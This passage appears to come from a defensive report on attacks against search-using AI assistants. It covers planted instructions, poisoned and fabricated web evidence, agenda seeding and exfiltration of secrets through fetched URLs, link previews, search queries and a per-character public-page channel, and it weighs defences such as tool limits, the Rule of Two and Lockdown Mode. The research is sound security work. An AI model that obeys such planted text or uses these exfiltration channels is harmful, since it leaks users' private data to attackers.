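These inputs are illustrative. An exposure rate of 1 percent is probably too high for planted instructions in ordinary searches, since malicious content of any kind appeared in about 1.4 percent of the searches in the coding benchmark. But it may be far too low when an attacker has chosen a specific target. At that exposure rate, keeping the yearly risk below 1 percent would require an attack success rate below about 0.03 percent, or one in 3,600.

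The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and repeated tests contradict this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an older Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases. If attempts were independent, at least one of 100 would succeed in over 99 percent of cases, but the measured figure was 63 percent. Attacks evidently succeed within a few attempts in some scenarios and fail repeatedly in others, so the formula can overstate the risk to a typical user and understate it for a user whose work resembles the more vulnerable scenarios.

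A page whose planted instructions work against one copy of an assistant will often work against the others until the developer notices, so successful attacks are likely to come in bursts. This clustering doesn't change the average number of successful attacks across all of an operator's customers.

In the formula, a filter that cuts e to a sixth helps as much as training that cuts s to a sixth, and using both would seem to lower the risk 36-fold. The real gain will be smaller if the filter and the model recognise the same warning signs, because the pages that get past the filter will then be the ones the model is most likely to obey.

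## What if the page carries false information instead of instructions?

Suppose the programmer's assistant could separate instructions from data perfectly. In the forum thread about the error, someone has written that an outdated certificate check causes the error and that switching the check off is harmless. The comment contains no instructions, so the assistant correctly treats it as data. It draws the conclusion that the data supports and passes it on to the programmer, who then switches off a check they needed.

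Separating instructions from data stops a page from changing the question the assistant is answering, but false information on the page can still affect the answer. Search is useful only because what the assistant reads can change what it says. To guard against false information, the programmer depends on the model's judgement of which sources to believe.

The immediate harm is a false answer, which can lead to the other two harms. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page, exposed his private key in the process, and lost about $2,500. The account comes from a Twitter thread, so it is weak evidence, but ChatGPT needed no tool except search to cause this loss.

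Search results also include unreliable pages that no attacker planted. Dong and colleagues classed 4.3 percent of 8,933 high-ranking search results as content farms or similarly poor sites. They also asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 health questions with and without search. Search changed its yes-or-no answer on 46 questions, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

### Manipulated recommendations

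An early attack on recommendations still relied on instructions. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr planted text on third-party web pages and changed the recommendations of live search systems built on language models. Luo and colleagues repeat the paper's warning that this creates a prisoner's dilemma. Every site owner has a reason to manipulate the model whatever the others do, but if they all do, nobody keeps the advantage and the recommendations get worse.

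Sellers can also manipulate recommendations without writing any instructions. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 television investigation into this practice. The investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials across the web. Several chatbots then named it among their top choices for a health bracelet. This is a single case with no success rate, but it happened on the live web.

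### One false page among real ones

The experiment by Dong and colleagues, cited earlier for its 90.5 percent success rate, measured the effect of a single bad page. A language model wrote the 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful output, misinformation and planted instructions. In each case, a user asks an innocent question and a program fetches five genuine Google results with their text. The program then adds one unreliable website, also written by a language model, to the end of the list.

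Dong and colleagues tested 17 models in up to three designs. In the simplest, a program searches once for the user's exact words. With tool calling, the model decides whether to search and may do so up to three times. The deep-research design breaks the question into parts and looks for gaps in what it has found. They ran only a few of the models in this last design.

| Model and design | Planted instructions | Misinformation | All five risks |
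|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, single search | 88.9% | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, tool calling | 79.4% | 90.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, deep research | 9.4% | 77.2% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5, single search | 5.0% | 35.6% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, single search | 18.6% | 18.1% | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, tool calling | 2.8% | 10.6% | 4.6% |

The newest models tested, GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 models, did far better than GPT-4.1-mini. The third row is the most informative because the deep-research design protected GPT-4.1-mini from most planted instructions but from few false claims.

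These rates are high partly because Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if the bad page fooled Qwen3-8B, so they don't measure the chance that an arbitrary false page will succeed. On the other hand, the researchers did not ask for persuasive pages, and success rates against other models rose when they selected cases that fooled the stronger GPT-5-mini.

A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites made little difference. Screening the results first with a second copy of GPT-4.1-mini caught 44.2 percent of the bad sites and roughly halved the attack success rate. GPT-4.1-mini could therefore detect many of these pages when that was its only task, even though it treated most of them as reliable when answering the user.

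Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, put the false page at the top of the list instead of the end. They generated four miniature internets containing thousands of linked articles, and discarded any question that a strong model could answer without searching. Each model attempted each of the remaining 587 questions ten times under normal conditions and ten times with one false article as the top result of its first search. The false article contained invented statistics or studies that contradicted the truth. The true articles remained available, and the models could search without limit.

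GPT-5 answered 65.1 percent of the questions correctly under normal conditions and 18.2 percent with the false article. OpenAI's o3 fell from 48.4 to 16.7 percent, and GPT-4o from 27.2 to 3.8 percent. The models barely reacted to the conflict between sources. GPT-5 averaged 6.6 tool calls, up from 6.5, and the models remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

This effect is much larger than the one GPT-5 showed in Dong's tests, and several differences could explain it. The false article came first, and the model had no knowledge to check it against. GPT-5 also got a third of the questions wrong without any attack, so the task was already hard for it. The programmer's assistant is in a similar position when it searches for an exact, obscure error message, since it may know nothing about the error except what the top result contains.

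### Asking each page separately

The natural remedy is to compare sources, but when a model reads ten results together, one confidently worded page may affect how it interprets the other nine. Xiang and colleagues (2024) designed RobustRAG to prevent this. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the model answers the question from each result separately, and the system securely combines the answers. This gives a provable guarantee as long as the number of false results stays below a limit.

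For simplicity, suppose RobustRAG combined answers by majority vote. A programmer asks which version of a package fixed a bug, and the search returns ten results. If the model gets the answer 2.31 from nine accurate pages and 2.29 from one false page, 2.31 wins nine to one. An attacker can make the false page as long and persuasive as they like, but it still gets only one vote. If the attacker has six coordinated pages in the results, the false answer wins six to four, even though the model read every page correctly.

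More generally, let h be the number of honest pages that lead to the right answer and k the number of false pages that agree on a wrong one. The attacker wins when k > h. Honest pages that don't answer the question don't count toward h, so the attacker may need fewer than six false pages. If only two honest pages give the fix for an obscure error, three false pages are enough.

Voting works well against independent mistakes. If each of ten results had a 10 percent chance of being false, independently of the rest, six or more would be false about once in 6,800 searches. But an attacker's pages aren't independent. Someone who can get one page into the results may be able to get six in, and a hostile search provider can supply all ten.

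The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as a version number, and it can miss an answer that depends on combining two pages. Luo and colleagues add that the guarantee covers only one round of searching, not research in which the first results determine the next query.

### Fabricated support

Most agents read several pages and decide which to believe, rather than taking a vote among them, so an attacker can try to make a false claim look well supported. Bi and colleagues tested this by keeping the invented brands and claims the same and changing only how the pages presented them.

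At the first level, the claim is simply stated in a personal or forum post. At the second, it appears in a buying guide, ranking or review. At the third, official-looking pages support it with ratings, certifications, reports and customer feedback. Bi and colleagues added 770 such pages per level to a collection of 72,039 real pages and gave ten agents 120 shopping questions.

The table shows how often the final answer presented an invented brand positively, counting only runs in which the agent had come across it. Even calling a brand "worth considering" counted as positive. The cautious prompt warned the agents about poisoned content.

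| Agent | Bare claim, usual prompt | Fabricated support, usual prompt | Bare claim, cautious prompt | Fabricated support, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 69.4% | 35.5% | 60.3% |

Fabricated support made most agents easier to fool, though not Kimi-K3 under the usual prompt. These models are much newer than Dong's but still often endorsed invented brands. The comparison is loose because it takes less to get a weak recommendation for a bracelet than to cause most of the harms in Dong's test cases.

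The cautious prompt did make agents check more. The share of runs in which an agent looked for independent evidence about the brand and opened a new, honest page rose from about 2 to 17 percent. This share was the same at all three levels, but agents given the cautious prompt endorsed the brand more often at the third level (38.6 percent of runs) than at the first (28.6 percent).

The detailed results from Bi and colleagues suggest that agents given the cautious prompt seldom checked an invented brand after accepting it, but that checking usually worked when they did. In 23 runs with that prompt, an agent visibly accepted an invented brand and then found independent evidence, and in 17 of them it dropped the brand from its recommendations. The paper's abstract says instead that the prompt "rarely converts verification into recovery", and Luo and colleagues repeat this. The numbers are too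 small to show whether fabricated support also makes an agent less willing to change its mind.

Explicit reasoning helped both models that Bi and colleagues tested with and without it. With the usual prompt, it lowered the rate from 47.8 to 38.1 percent for Kimi-K3 and from 50.3 to 34.2 percent for Qwen3.8-27B. Caution raised token use by about a quarter on average and made the answers slightly less useful.

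### Changing the criteria

Comparing sources works only if honest pages address the disputed point. Luo and colleagues devised an attack called agenda seeding that introduces a point no honest page mentions.

The experiment covered 20 categories of product, such as portable power stations, with five invented models in each. In each category, one model led on three of four ordinary criteria, and the attacker wanted to promote the third-best model. An agent searched in three rounds and wrote a report ranking the models. Each category had 18 honest pages, or six in a sparse version that imitated a little-discussed topic.

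The attacker published three pages on three sites. In agenda seeding, the first page is a buying guide that matches the usual ranking and doesn't mention the attacker's product. It adds a made-up measure, such as a "Transient Load Stability Index", that reviewers have supposedly overlooked. The other two pages, a laboratory report and a technical explainer, put the attacker's product far ahead on that measure.

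| Attacker's three pages | Attacker's product ranked first, 18 honest pages | Attacker's product ranked first, 6 honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the product | 0% | 6% |
| The same praise, plus an instruction to AI assistants | 5% | 1% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

Ordinary praise failed because the agents compared sources. They cited the promotional pages in nearly every run but sided with the honest majority. In agenda seeding, no page contradicts the laboratory report, because no other source mentions the index. Without an attack, the agents chose the best product every time. With agenda seeding, they chose it in 80 percent of runs when there were 18 honest pages and in 64 percent when there were six.

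In one run, Kimi-K3 read the buying guide, searched for the index by name, and found the laboratory report. It then ranked the attacker's power station first, although that product did not lead on any of the ordinary criteria.

The models differed greatly in how much weight they gave the index. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the index in every report but ranked the attacker's product first in only 2.5 percent of runs with 18 honest pages and 7.5 percent with six. Qwen3.8-Flash ranked it first in 22.5 and 47.5 percent. A better model may resist much of this attack. Luo and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, and Bi's results suggest that leaving it on would have helped them resist.

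Some of the 3,520 runs in this experiment tested four defences on the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

| Defence | Attacker's product ranked first under agenda seeding | Best product ranked first without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% |
| Detector for planted instructions | 20.0% | 100% |
| Dropping follow-up queries that stray from the question | 20.0% | 100% |
| Telling the agent to cross-check sources | 8.8% | 86.2% |
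| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 100% |

Telling the agent to cross-check cut the attack's success by more than half, but mainly because the agent became more reluctant to recommend anything. It declined to pick a product in 12.5 percent of runs without an attack.

Luo and colleagues designed provenance tagging, which tracks why the agent searched for something. If a query depends on a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far, a program tags the query and any page first found through it. The agent must not let a criterion that rests only on tagged pages decide the ranking. The rule exists because a search for a made-up index will return pages about that index, so those pages are not independent evidence that the index matters.

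The defence did not reduce recommendation quality, but it activated in only 21.2 percent of attacked runs. It is also easy to evade. When the attacker mentioned the index on a second site, tagging lowered the attack's success rate only from 18.8 to 17.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A program that counts websites can't easily tell whether the same person is behind two of them.

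### Steering the next search

Agenda seeding works partly by changing what the agent looks up next. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *FORGE*. They gave 25 research questions to gpt-researcher, an open-source agent, running on OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. For each question, they wrote five false documents that built an argument step by step, each treating the conclusions of the earlier ones as established. For a question about commercial nuclear fusion, the documents built to the conclusion that mainstream magnetic fusion had failed and an alternative called sonofusion was taking over.

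Pan and colleagues then extracted 30 claims from each report and calculated the share that matched the false documents. They weighted the claims by their likely influence on a reader, from 4 for a plain fact to 8 for a claim that frames the whole topic. When all five false documents appeared alongside real web results, the weighted share was 26.4 percent.

To separate the effect of the agent's plan from that of its evidence, they saved the lists of sub-questions from runs with one false document and runs with five, then reused each list with a different number of false documents available.

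| Sub-questions taken from | One false document available | Five false documents available |
|---|---|---|
| A run with one false document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| A run with five false documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Adding four more false documents had no effect when the agent's sub-questions were taken from the run with one false document. The extra documents mattered only once the attacker had influenced the agent's sub-questions. A filter that judges each page separately can miss this attack, because the damage may come from a follow-up question that looks reasonable.

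Their defence, root query anchoring, repeats the user's original question to the agent every time it plans a further search. On ten of the questions, it cut the weighted share from 38.5 to 18.3 percent and also improved the reports. Luo and colleagues tested a different defence based on the same idea, which discards follow-up queries whose meaning is too far from the original question. It didn't help against agenda seeding. A query about a power station's stability index is still about power stations, so the filter let most such queries through. The agents also often found the attacker's pages in their first search, before there were any follow-up queries to discard.

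Pan and colleagues regard their web figures as an upper bound, because the simulation left out spam filters and site reputation. An attacker on the real web would first have to get several pages into the same set of results.

### True but misleading evidence

An attacker can mislead a model without writing anything false. If a user asks which film officially won Best Picture, the search may return an accurate page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Lazy Grounding* to illustrate a failure in which the model answers the user's question with the correct answer to a related one.

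Researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and wrote close variants with different answers. They added accurate documents about the variants to the material the agent could search. Across three models and the four benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The largest drop was for Tongyi DeepResearch on the xbench benchmark, from 69.3 to 52.0 percent. On the same questions, GPT-5 mini fell from 65.0 to 52.7 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash only from 74.3 to 71.0 percent.

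Gemini seems to have resisted the false information because it rarely opened the added documents. Both Gemini's and Tongyi's search results included them in all 100 runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 runs and Gemini in two. On another benchmark, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0 to 52.3 percent, apparently because it used some of the accurate neighbouring facts as clues.

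Fact-checking would not flag any of these documents, so it helps more to check whether the evidence fits the question. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep track of the question's exact conditions and state what each source supported, the share of runs in which it gave the neighbouring answer fell from 20.7 to 14.3 percent. But overall accuracy under attack rose only from 52.0 to 53.7 percent.

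Programmers run into this problem even without an attacker. A fix that works in version 2 of a library may delete the wrong files in version 3, and a forum answer may omit the version. An attacker could exploit this by promoting an answer that was accurate when written but recommends a package now known to have a security hole.

### What a citation can prove

Assistants usually cite their sources, so a reader can check whether the cited page supports the answer. That check is worth making because Liu, Zhang and Liang found in 2023 that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences generative search engines wrote (cited by Luo and colleagues).

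But a citation check only tests whether the answer matches its source, not whether the source is true. A report that accurately cites the fake laboratory test of a power station passes, and the reader may trust it more because it has a footnote. Luo and colleagues call this citation laundering. One false claim among dozens of properly supported ones is especially easy to miss, since few readers check every link.

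Citation checks are more useful against Lazy Grounding, because a strict checker could detect that the source answers a different question. Citations also show readers where a claim came from. A reader who sees that a power station ranked first because of an index found only on three unfamiliar websites has good reason to ignore the ranking.

The programmer can also test the proposed fix by running it. That would quickly expose a wrong version number, but it wouldn't show that the advice to switch off the certificate check is harmful, because the error would disappear as promised and the new weakness would cause no visible problem.

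### Would a person do better?

In the most direct comparison, Shah and Ozgur gave people a random sample of questions from one of their four miniature internets. People answered 98 percent correctly under normal conditions and 93 percent with the false article, a drop of 5 percentage points compared with GPT-5's 47. GPT-5's failure was therefore not due to a lack of evidence, since someone who compared the sources could answer the questions.

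This doesn't show that an ordinary searcher would do as well. Shah and Ozgur also used the human results to confirm that their questions were sound, which requires careful readers. A programmer trying to fix an error before a deadline may well copy the first plausible answer. The models in the comparison are also old, and a newer one might lose much less accuracy.

People also buy things because of fake reviews, but the main results of Dong, Bi and Luo compare the newer models only with other models. So it isn't clear whether shoppers who read the same fabricated certificates and reviews would reject the invented brands more often than Claude Opus 4.8 did.

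A fair test would give people and current models the same results and the same time limit. It should also include a third group who see only the assistant's answer, since most people would use the product that way. If nine of ten results disagree with the first, a person who reads them all can see the conflict, but a summary may leave it out.

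## Does limiting the tools a model may call make searching safe?

A misled assistant can still do only what its tools permit. If the operator never connected an email tool, the model may write a request to email the password file to a stranger, but no program will carry it out. Unlike training and filtering, this protection does not depend on detecting the hostile text.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an assistant to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie and some of the lies will work, so the company caps the refunds. OpenAI argues for limiting assistants in the same way because the attacks it sees increasingly resemble the tricks people play on one another. Outside researchers reported one such attack in 2025, an email that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. It claimed the assistant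 had full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In tests with one user request, it worked half the time. OpenAI says detectors usually miss such text.

OpenAI analyses these attacks in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous once the attacker has that influence. An assistant that searches the web always has a source, so limiting its tools means removing sinks.

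### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and external communication that could carry data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the model has to be able to read the data, the attacker's text has to reach the model, and the data has to get back to the attacker.

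The programmer's assistant has all three, and so did Google's Antigravity, a programming tool with a built-in agent. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes how PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that looked like an integration guide. Google's Gemini model collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, then leaked them by opening a malicious site in its browser.

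The trifecta covers only data theft. A hijacked assistant with no private data could still send abusive email to the programmer's colleagues, and untrusted content alone can make it give a false answer.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and widens two of the three conditions. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

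- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" includes making a payment or deleting a file, so the rule also covers actions that an attacker causes the agent to take. An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check.

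Meta gives an example for each pair. A travel assistant searches the web and has the customer's details (A and B), so the customer must confirm every booking, and the assistant may not visit web addresses it constructed itself. A research assistant reads pages and fills in forms on any site (A and C), so it runs in a browser without saved logins and receives little private information beyond the request. A coding agent changes production systems (B and C), so the operator filters its data by author.

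Meta offers the Agents Rule of Two as protection against only the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and lists misinformation in the agent's response as one of the things the rule does not prevent. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe", which is too strong. The research assistant could write a false report without access to any private data, and a hijacker could use its ability to fill in forms to post spam.

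The rule also depends on what the operator considers sensitive. Holiday photos may not be secret, but their owner would not want a hijacked assistant to delete them. Counting by session creates another gap if the assistant has long-term memory, because text from a hostile page can return weeks later in a session that appears to have only B and C.

### Removing tools one at a time

The programmer's assistant starts with four tools, which let it search, fetch pages, read private files and send email. The table shows what happens if the operator removes email, then file access, then page fetching.

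| Tools left | Hijacked action | Leaked data | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, page fetching, private files, email | Yes, messages in the programmer's name | Yes, by email, in a fetched address or in a query | Yes |
| Search, page fetching, private files | Rarely, if opening an address triggers something, such as a sign-up | Yes, in a fetched address or in a query | Yes |
| Search, page fetching | As above | Only what the conversation contains | Yes |
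| Search | Only unwanted searches | Only what the conversation contains, and mainly to the search provider | Yes |

Removing the email tool stops most hijacked actions but leaves two other ways to leak a password file. Removing access to files does more to prevent leaks, but the conversation may still contain private information. For example, an error message can include a user name, the address of an internal server or a password. Also removing the page fetcher prevents the model from connecting directly to an attacker's website.

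The last column is the same in every row. An assistant that can only search can still find the forum comment that recommends turning off the certificate check, and the programmer can still follow the comment's advice. Luo and colleagues similarly point out that most research agents only read the web, so they do harm mainly through the reports they write.

Removing each tool also makes the assistant less useful. Without email, the programmer has to email a colleague themselves, which is a small loss. Without file access, they must find the relevant lines of the configuration file and paste them in. Without the fetcher, the assistant has only the text the search provider returns, which may leave out the paragraph that explains the error.

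### What a read-only tool sends out

A tool that only fetches pages can still leak private data, because the address it requests can carry that data to an attacker's server. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), websites commonly log every address that visitors request, so the attacker can read the data in the log. The request may be for an image or a link preview, which loads in the background without the user noticing.

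Rall and colleagues tested 28 models using white text on a blog post that told an agent to look up a secret and send it out in a web address. They tried 12 versions of each of 89 attack templates, making 1,068 attempts per model. Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4 percent of attempts and Qwen3-235B in 28.3 percent. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never leaked it, and 15 leaked it in fewer than 2 percent of attempts. Larger models were not consistently safer.

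A low average leak rate offers less protection than it seems to, because most of the rewording and encoding weakened the attacks, and an attacker would choose the strongest version. The small model gpt-oss-20b leaked in only 1 percent of attempts, but about 11 of the texts still worked, and an attacker who can test texts on the same model needs only one. However, Rall and colleagues sent the agent straight to the hostile page, so their figures leave out the difficulty of getting the page into search results. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

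An attack may work even if the model never opens the hostile page. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) put instructions in the titles and descriptions that software collects automatically to preview a link. An agent built on the small model Qwen2.5 7B leaked data in about 89 percent of 480 runs. That rate is a poor guide to current products, because the model was weak and the secret was already in its context. A more general finding is that checks on the agent's final answer missed 95 percent of the successful attacks, because the answer was a normal summary and the leak had happened in an earlier request. The attack could also split a secret across several requests, which defeats a filter that looks for the whole secret in a single request.

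Search queries also carry data, but they send it to the search provider. If a forum comment tells the assistant to use the contents of the password file as a search query, the commenter won't see the password unless they can read the provider's logs. A hostile provider, however, can plant the same instruction in its search results and read the password in the next query. A search tool is therefore enough for such a provider to steal data from an assistant that can read private files.

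A hijacked model can also leak private data through its written answer. According to PromptArmor, messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram automatically load links to show a preview. If the model writes a link with private data in its address, the app sends the attacker the data before anyone clicks. The agent program OpenClaw is vulnerable to this by default when used through Telegram. An operator who has removed the page fetcher therefore also needs to check whether the program that displays the answer fetches pages.

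### What ordinary queries reveal

Search queries can reveal secrets even if nobody has planted instructions. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,001 research tasks, 790 of which required both a company's internal documents and public web pages. Each task is a chain of questions in which the answer to one supplies a term for the next.

In one example, the agent looks for the 2020 traffic growth of a company called Lee's Market. Its first two web queries are about that growth. It finds the figure, 15 percent, in an internal document, and then searches the web for the year in which Instagram's content share was 15 percent. No single query reveals the secret, but an observer who sees them in order can guess that Lee's Market's traffic grew by 15 percent. This is the mosaic effect, in which harmless pieces of information become revealing when combined.

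A second language model played the observer, who might be a search provider or someone with access to the provider's logs. It saw only the queries and tried to work out private facts about the company. Gurung and colleagues counted a leak if the observer got at least one fact fully or partly right. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Version of the model | Tasks fully solved | Tasks with a leak |
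|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve the tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| The same, with all names removed from its queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Training the model only to solve the tasks made leaks more common, partly because the model learned to search more. Telling the original model to be careful reduced leaks only to 25.5 percent, mostly because it searched less.

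The privacy training penalises the specific queries that give something away. Let P be a classifier's estimate of the probability that a set of queries leaks private information, w the latest batch of queries, and W the recent queries including w. The penalty is the largest of

0,  P(w) − 0.5,  and  P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5)

The middle term is large when the latest batch leaks something by itself. The last term is large when the batch leaks something in combination with earlier batches, because adding w raises the probability for the whole set. After this training, the model made 5.1 web queries per task, up from the original's 3.8, but named the company in 16.8 percent of them, down from 42.9 percent.

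These rates come from tasks that Gurung and colleagues built to make leaks likely, using documents from three synthetic companies. The observer also saw every query in a single task, with no one else's queries mixed in, which is close to the worst case. But when Claude Opus 4.7 replaced the weaker model as the observer on the same 100 tasks, the measured leak rate for the privacy-trained version rose from 7.3 to 14.3 percent.

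Removing all names from the queries lowered the share of solved tasks by 5.5 percentage points. The loss would probably be larger for the programmer, because searching for an error is of little use without the name of the package that produced it. If the assistant had no access to private files, its queries could not together reveal what those files contain, except for anything the programmer pastes into the conversation.

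### Lists of approved sites

An operator who wants to keep the page fetcher can restrict it to approved sites. For the programmer, these might include the official Python documentation, the main package index and two or three forums. An attacker can still put instructions in a comment on an approved forum, but an instruction to open the attacker's own website will fail. Lan and colleagues found that lists of approved sites, and checks on where links redirect, were considerably more effective than defences in the prompt.

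OpenAI explains that a list of approved addresses is not enough because many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other sites. A link can begin at an approved address and end at the attacker's server, so the fetcher has to check every address along the way. Some approved services also fetch addresses on a user's behalf, and trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* describes this as a way to leak data even when the fetcher contacts only approved servers.

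OpenAI also objects that strict lists produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, and users learn to click through them. In Zhang and colleagues' test, blocking eight platforms that host user content barely lowered the quality of reports, but a list that allows only a dozen sites excludes far more of the web.

Developers can choose which domains Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, may contact and which types of web request it may send. OpenAI showed these settings when it introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for such features. If developers allow only requests that read pages, Codex can't submit most forms, but it can still send data by putting it in the addresses it requests.

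### Stored copies instead of live pages

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode blocks leaks through the page fetcher by limiting browsing to stored copies of pages. According to OpenAI's help page as of the end of October 2026, the mode also disables deep research, agent mode and file downloads, and stops ChatGPT from displaying web images in regular responses. Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, cannot use the network. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls the trade-off significant.

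OpenAI offered the setting to organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The company says most users do not need it and recommends it for people such as executives and security teams. Users can turn it off for a single chat. This makes the loss of features easier to accept, but it also lets users remove the protection just when a task requires the live web.

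On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live connections to outside services, and changes made through apps, when they conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app make changes if an attacker might see the result. For example, adding a line to a shared document can leak a password as effectively as sending an email if the attacker can read the document.

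Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex. A programmer who turned it on in ChatGPT and then asked Codex to fix the error would have to restrict Codex's network access separately.

OpenAI has not published a measurement of how much useful work Lockdown Mode prevents. The loss will vary greatly by task. Stored copies of an old Python library's documentation may serve the programmer well, but they won't help with a bug that appeared yesterday.

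### Checking whether an address is already public

OpenAI's link check allows live fetching but tries to stop the model from putting private data in a web address. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public addresses and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT loads a page or image automatically, a program looks for the exact address in that record. OpenAI reasons that an address already on the public web is much less likely to contain a particular user's secrets. If the address is not in the record, ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning.

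Under this rule, an ordinary article loads normally, but an address that ends in the programmer's password does not, because no crawler has seen that address. The check protects only against leaks of private data through the address. OpenAI says the check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

An attacker can still get data out of a model that may open only public addresses by controlling which ones it opens. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes a website with 36 public pages, one for each letter and digit. The attacker plants an instruction for the model to spell out a secret by opening the page for each character in turn. Every address is public, so the model is allowed to open it, and the website's log records the sequence.

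If the attacker has n public pages and the model opens k of them, the sequence can carry up to

k × log₂ n bits

With 36 pages, each request carries about 5.2 bits, or one character, so a 20-character password takes 20 requests. Using 4,096 pages raises this to 12 bits per request, enough to send a random 128-bit key in 11 requests. This attack is much harder than copying a password into an address, because the model would have to follow a long, unusual instruction without making mistakes.

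Rehberger suggests storing each response for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either measure would stop the model from reusing the page for a letter that appears twice. An attacker could respond by publishing a separate page for each character in each position, or 720 pages for a 20-character password. Limiting the number of requests would work better. Three requests to a site with 4,096 pages can carry at most 36 bits, far too few for a key but more than enough for a four-digit PIN. A low limit would be inconvenient for a research agent that needs to open dozens of pages.

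Incomplete coverage has been another problem. Rehberger reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023, and the company added its first check that December. He later found ways around the check and places where OpenAI had not applied it, including the macOS and iOS apps. Microsoft addressed the same leak in Bing Chat in May 2023 by generally preventing the page from loading images, which is a cruder restriction but easier to implement correctly.

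By March 2026, OpenAI had extended this protection, which it calls Safe Url, to searches as well as page visits in Deep Research. Safe Url is meant to detect when a request would send something the assistant learned in the conversation to an outside party. OpenAI then either blocks the request or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation. OpenAI says the model refuses most attacks before they reach this check, but it gives no figures for how many leaks the check misses. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while the model leaked in up to 100 percent of attempts through the API. The researchers did not establish what caused the difference.

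### Withdrawing tools after an untrusted read

The tools available to the assistant can also change during a session. Meta describes a one-way switch in which an agent first uses the internet without access to internal systems, then loses its ability to communicate before it gains that access. For the programmer's assistant, this would work as follows:

1. The session starts with search and page fetching, but no file access or email.
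2. The assistant looks up the error and collects possible fixes.
3. The operator's program turns off search, page fetching and every other outgoing connection for the rest of the session.
4. The program lets the assistant read the configuration file, and the assistant writes its answer.

A hostile comment from the second step is still in the context at the fourth, and could contain an instruction to read the password file as well. The model might follow it, but would have no tool for sending the file's contents. The program that displays the answer must not load links or images, because doing so could send the contents to an outside server. If the assistant needs to search again, the programmer has to start a new session with an empty context.

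The order of tool calls matters because search both brings in untrusted text and sends data out. Suppose the assistant reads the configuration file and then searches. Even if the operator withdraws email and file access as soon as the results arrive, the file's contents are already in the context, and the next query could send them to the search server. To prevent that, the operator would have to withdraw search too after the first set of results.

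OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and drafts replies. It warns that requiring approval before the agent sends a reply limits what it can send, but the agent has still read the records, and they could still leave by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both the data an agent can read and the effects it can have outside.

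The one-way switch suits the programmer's task only when the error message is enough to search with. If the cause of the error appears only in the configuration file, the assistant would need to read the file before it knew what to look up. The programmer could read the file and write the query themselves, which keeps the file private but leaves them doing part of the work. Designs that track individual pieces of data through a program are meant to avoid this all-or-nothing choice.

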